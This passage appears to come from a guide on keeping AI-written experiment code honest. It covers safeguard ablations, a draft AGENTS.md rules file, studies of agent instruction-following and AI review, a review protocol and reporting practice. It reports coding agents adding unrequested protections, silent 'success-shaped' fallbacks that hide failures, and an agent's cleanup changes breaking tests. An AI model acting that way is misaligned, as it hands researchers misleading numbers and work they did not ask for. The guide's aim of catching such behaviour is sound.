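Five safeguards have 32 on-and-off combinations, which is too many to test if each run needs a lot of compute. A practical subset takes 12 runs per seed: one with all five on, one with all five off, five with a single safeguard off, and five with a single safeguard on. If switching off any one safeguard changes the result little but switching off all five changes it a lot, some safeguards are handling cases that others would otherwise handle. The number of cases in each average also shows when cases have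 moved from one safeguard to another.

### Choosing a setting after seeing the results

Each of these tests produces alternative versions of the result, and a researcher may be tempted to keep the one they like best. Suppose steering has no real effect and the researcher tries five clamp settings. If each setting had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Settings tested on the same data aren't independent, so the true chance is usually lower, but still above 5%.

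Researchers should therefore not decide whether to keep a safeguard based on how it changes the result. A clamp on valid activations should be removed whether its removal strengthens the finding or eliminates it. If a constant needs tuning, researchers can choose it on separate data and then keep it fixed, as *FearCaut-Qwen* did with its steering strengths before testing any buildings. If two equally defensible settings give different results, the write-up should include both.

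Choosing whether to test can introduce the same bias. A researcher who looks for safeguards only after a disappointing result will remove the ones that weakened the effect and miss those that strengthened it.

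## Instructing the assistant, reviewing its changes and reporting what remains

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions that developers can give their coding models to discourage unnecessary error handling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to an older coding model, includes a sample prompt with instructions to pass errors on instead of suppressing them, and never to use broad exception handlers or "success-shaped fallbacks". Assigning a score of 0.0 when a verdict can't be parsed would be such a fallback.

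Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has similar text for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tended to do more than users asked. The text tells the model to leave out error handling, fallbacks and validation for situations that can't happen, and to validate only at system boundaries, such as user input and outside services. Anthropic recommends testing advice written for one model before using it with another.

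Both companies wrote for general software, and their advice doesn't cover everything an experiment needs. Neither sample mentions clamps, epsilon terms or normalization. OpenAI's prompt allows an early return on invalid input if the code logs the problem, but if the failure is then scored as 0.0, it still lowers the average. The same prompt tells the model to deliver working code and make reasonable assumptions about missing details, which could encourage an agent to replace a missing dataset. Anthropic's advice to trust internal code would discourage an assertion that every probability lies between 0 and 1, although such a check adds almost no overhead and can expose a bug upstream.

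### A draft instruction file

Coding agents read standing instructions from a text file in the repository, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. The following draft is a proposal for experiments, and nobody has tested it:

```
# Rules for experiment code

This code produces measurements, and a wrong number can end up in a paper. The program should therefore stop when something fails, even though we would have to rerun it.

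- Errors: catch only a specific, expected exception, around the one line that
  raises it. Record the case as missing and count it. Do not give it a score.
- Missing data, models or packages: stop and name what is missing. Use
  synthetic data only when the task asks for it.
- Clamps, epsilon terms, nan_to_num, normalization: add one only if the task or
  METHODS.md specifies it. If a value is NaN, infinite or out of range, find the
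  step that produced it and report back before changing the code.
- Unstable formulas: use an exact rewrite, such as log_softmax or log1p.
- Approved safeguards: call record() first, and add the line, the constant and
  the reason to SAFEGUARDS.md.
- Assertions and tests: keep them. Add assertions for shapes, ranges and counts.
- Final message: list every safeguard you added, changed or removed, or write
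  "none". Report a check as passed only if you ran it in this session.
```

`METHODS.md` is the team's description of the experiment, `SAFEGUARDS.md` is the inventory, and `record()` is the counter from the earlier examples. The file opens with a reason because Anthropic advises explaining why an instruction matters. Anthropic also recommends telling the model what to do rather than what not to do, so most of the rules are written that way. The last rule adapts a prompt that Anthropic recommends for agents handling payments or figures that other people rely on. The reviewer can compare the list in the final message with the diff.

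An instruction file's location determines when it applies. OpenAI's Codex combines the instruction files from the repository's top folder down to the folder where the agent is working, and files in deeper folders override those above them. A team can therefore put these rules in its experiments folder and keep the fallbacks in its web dashboard, provided the agent starts in the right folder.

### Whether agents follow instructions

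The most direct evidence comes from *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), which tested a trivial rule. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with a file telling the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. None of the 1,669 functions written without the file had the comment. With the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 60–68% of functions in the main comparisons. The file's length (25 to 500 lines) and the rule's position in it made no detectable difference.

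The task mattered more, with compliance at 71% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Within a session, the odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function. In the dashboard task, the rate for one type of file fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% in functions 16 to 23, although other types held steady. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and recommends an independent replication. If it holds, shorter sessions would help, and code written late in a long session would need closer review.

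A rule against clamps could be easier to follow than the comment rule, because the agent doesn't have to remember an action for every function. It could also be harder, because the agent has to recognize a clamp as a safeguard and judge whether the task called for it. McMillan leaves open whether the findings transfer to more demanding instructions.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) also found that agents generally followed the instructions in such files. The agents ran more tests and read more of the repository, which raised the cost without improving the results. That is a reason to leave general descriptions of the project out of the file.

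Another experiment tested instructions that explicitly mention silent safeguards. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, gave a 30-billion-parameter open model 500 real bug reports, each under eight prompts that described different coding approaches. The "root cause" prompt forbade the model from ignoring exceptions or clamping outputs to hide a bad computation. The "defensive" prompt allowed deliberate clamping as one response to unusual input.

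The model solved 305 of the 500 problems with at least one of the eight prompts. In the same paper, eight attempts without these prompts solved 234 (46.8%), so the wording probably changed what the model wrote, although the paper doesn't present the two figures as a matched comparison. The paper measured whether the repair passed the tests, which doesn't show whether the root-cause prompt led to fewer clamps than the defensive one.

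*ParanoiaEval* remains the best evidence on unnecessary protection. Agents in that study added far less of it when the request stated a limit. But Luo and colleagues removed instruction files from the repositories they used, so the result applies only to limits stated in the request. Until someone tests limits in a standing instruction file, a researcher should repeat the most important limit in each request, for example "do not change the range of any value".

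A team can test its own file by giving an agent the same past task 20 times with the file and 20 times without it, then running the pattern search on the results. If unrequested safeguards appeared in 12 runs without the file and 4 with it, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). A reviewer would still have to look for safeguards, because 4 of the 20 runs with the file contained them.

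### A review protocol

The protocol here is also a proposal. It reserves line-by-line human reading for files that can change the reported number:

| Files | Who reads the diff | How closely |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics, losses, data loading, judge code, and code that changes activations | The researcher who made the request and a second person | Every changed line, plus the functions around it |
| Configuration, shared constants, tests | The researcher | Every changed line |
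| Plotting, documentation, command-line tools | The researcher, with an AI reviewer | A quick read for anything that computes or replaces a value |

Shared constants need a full reading because an epsilon term, like `TINY` in the probe script, may be defined far from where it is used. A plotting script that calculates an average belongs in the first group. A researcher who works alone can ask a colleague to read only that group.

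The review has four steps:

1. The researcher compares the diff with the request and moves unrequested changes into a separate commit.
2. Automated checks search the changed lines for handlers, clamps, added constants and normalization.
3. An AI reviewer in a new session receives the request, the diff and the inventory, and lists possible safeguards by line number. It does not edit the code or approve the change.
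4. The second person reads the first group of files, ideally before seeing how the change affects the result.

Any of these problems should block the merge:

- A failure in the measuring code produces a score, a default value or substitute data.
- A new clamp, epsilon term or normalization step has no entry in the inventory, or nobody can explain its constant.
- The change deletes or loosens an assertion or a test without a stated reason.
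- A known-answer case gives the wrong result, or a planted fault produces a normal score.
- The second person has not read the files in the first group.

Tests of some uses of AI review support keeping the AI reviewer in an advisory role. Mohsin and colleagues told their agent to assume that its own patch was wrong and to reject any repair that swallowed an exception or clamped a value. Between 78% and 85% of these audits changed no code. The agent solved 184 of the 500 problems with up to three audits per problem, compared with 189 in a single attempt without audits. The audited runs took about 4.6 times as many steps. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that asking Claude to check its answer against stated criteria catches errors reliably. Mohsin and colleagues used a smaller model from another company, which may explain the difference.

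With stronger models, *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) found that the built-in review commands in Claude Code and Codex helped agents anticipate more defects but reduced the share of tasks completed, by up to 14.6 percentage points. When prompted to look for further problems while coding, Claude Opus 5 anticipated one later fix but also made cleanup changes that broke the original task's tests. A reviewer that only lists problems, without editing the code, can't break tests this way.

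AI reviewers also produce many comments of little use. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 closed pull requests that only AI agents had reviewed. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the review commentary counted as useful. Across the wider sample, developers merged 45% of pull requests with AI-only review and 68% of those with human-only review. But merge rates don't measure how many bugs a reviewer finds, and projects may leave their less important changes to AI reviewers.

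### The cost of human review

Human review of every important line is a demanding standard compared with current practice. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded review by a person or an AI agent. Another 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human participation. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites this paper but incorrectly gives 61.4% as the share with no recorded human review.

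| Pull requests | No recorded review | AI review only | Some human participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all repositories (33,596) | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| By agents, repositories that also have human pull requests in the data (9,616) | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| By humans, same repositories (5,574) | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The last two rows show that, within the same repositories, people took part in reviewing agent and human code about equally often. But about 26% of the human comments on agent pull requests were commands to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Duma and colleagues also point out that maintainers may have read a change even if they left no comment.

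These figures may not apply to research code. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the 33,596 pull requests come from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, more than many research projects ever get. OpenAI Codex wrote 65% of them and Claude Code only 1.4%, so the total mostly reflects how people used one agent.

There is some evidence that agent code needs more checking. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged changes for up to 30 days and verified which later changes repaired them. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute rates were low, at 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for humans. About 70% of the fixes to agent changes came from the same agent. A count of human fixes would miss most of these, which may help explain the earlier finding that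 human bug fixes follow AI commits less often than expected by chance.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

The protocol reduces review time by having the second person read only the changes in the first group of files. If an assistant changes 2,000 lines in a week, 300 of them in that group, and a careful reader covers 200 lines an hour, the review takes an hour and a half instead of ten hours. If that is still too much, the team can wait to review exploratory code until it produces a result that someone intends to report.

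Smaller changes may also help. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a merged agent change with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Harder tasks take more commits, so splitting up a task wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by that much. It would, however, make an unexplained clamp easier to notice.

### Mismatches between papers and code

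A safeguard that stays in the code also has to appear in the write-up, and papers often differ from their code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) contains 92 real mismatches collected from GitHub issues and reproducibility studies, along with 543 synthetic ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that mismatches can arise when different people write the paper and the code, when authors simplify the text, or when the paper isn't updated after the code changes. An AI assistant makes the first cause more likely, because the person who describes the method may never have read the line of code that differs from the description.

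One of the real mismatches works much like a clamp. A paper described a network layer that multiplies each value f by σ and then adds μ, but the code first passed σ and μ through a sigmoid, which forces both to be between 0 and 1. With f = 2, σ = 3 and μ = −1, the published formula gives 5, while the code gives about 2.2.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych asked 22 language models to find the mismatches between each paper and its code. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real ones (46.7%), though newer models may do better. Components that appear in the code but not in the paper were the hardest to find, and an unreported safeguard is usually a mismatch of this kind. The models have nothing in the paper to compare it with and must determine whether the extra code matters.

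A warning from the models was more reliable than the absence of one. Across 20 papers, the researchers counted 129 mismatches, including those already known and those that three models found and humans confirmed. GPT-5 reported 66 of these and raised 9 false alarms. Having a model compare the draft paper with the code is therefore worthwhile before publication, but the two may still disagree even if it finds no mismatches.

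The benchmark excludes bugs and standard engineering details that papers normally leave out. Its example is a small epsilon added to a denominator for numerical stability, so the detection rates don't cover such terms. That convention is reasonable when the term has no measurable effect, but not for a patching score whose denominator can be close to zero.

### What to report

The write-up should list every remaining safeguard that can affect a reported number. Suppose the researcher with the probe script has removed the clamp, replaced the epsilon term with `logsigmoid`, fixed the cause of the NaN losses, and now reports accuracy. An appendix could contain this table (the counts are invented):

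| Step | Constant | Training | Plain | Steered | Reason and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out unreadable files | None | 2 of 4,000 | 3 of 1,000 | 41 of 1,000 | Damaged files; bounds reported with the result |
| Scale activations to length 1 | Minimum length 1e-12 | All; minimum never reached | All; minimum never reached | All; minimum never reached | Part of the method |
| Adam's denominator | 1e-8 | Changes updates by less than 1% | Not used | Not used | Library default; same accuracy with 1e-10 |

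The last column gives the reason for keeping each safeguard and the results of whichever of the six tests the team ran. Each condition has its own column so that readers can see whether a safeguard activated more often in one condition than in another.

The report should also give the failed cases next to the main result. For example, the probe is correct on 897 of 997 plain cases (90.0%) and 671 of 959 steered cases (70.0%). Counting the missing files as all wrong or all correct gives a range of 89.7% to 90.0% for the plain condition and 67.1% to 71.2% for the steered one. The drop in accuracy is therefore between 18.5 and 22.9 percentage points, whatever the missing files contain.

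The authors should also say which parts of the code an assistant wrote and who reviewed them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes open-source projects whose policies generally permit AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Projects with such policies tend to have more disclosure and longer reviews, although the policies may not have caused either. For an experiment, "an assistant wrote the data loader, and two authors read every line" is more useful than saying only that the authors used AI.

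Finally, the authors should release the code at the exact commit that produced the results. The latest version may contain safeguards that the reported run did not have, or lack some that it did. The program can record the commit itself and refuse to run if there are unsaved changes:

```python
import subprocess

def git(*args):
    return subprocess.check_output(["git", *args], text=True).strip()

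if git("status", "--porcelain"):
    raise RuntimeError("commit all changes before a reported run")
results["commit"] = git("rev-parse", "HEAD")
```

The check also counts new files that Git doesn't track, so `.gitignore` should list the output folder. The results file should include the configuration and the version of every library, since library defaults can change.

The reporting table and the commit check are proposals, like the review protocol. *SciCoQA* shows that mismatches occur and that current tools miss many of them, but it doesn't test whether either practice would prevent them.
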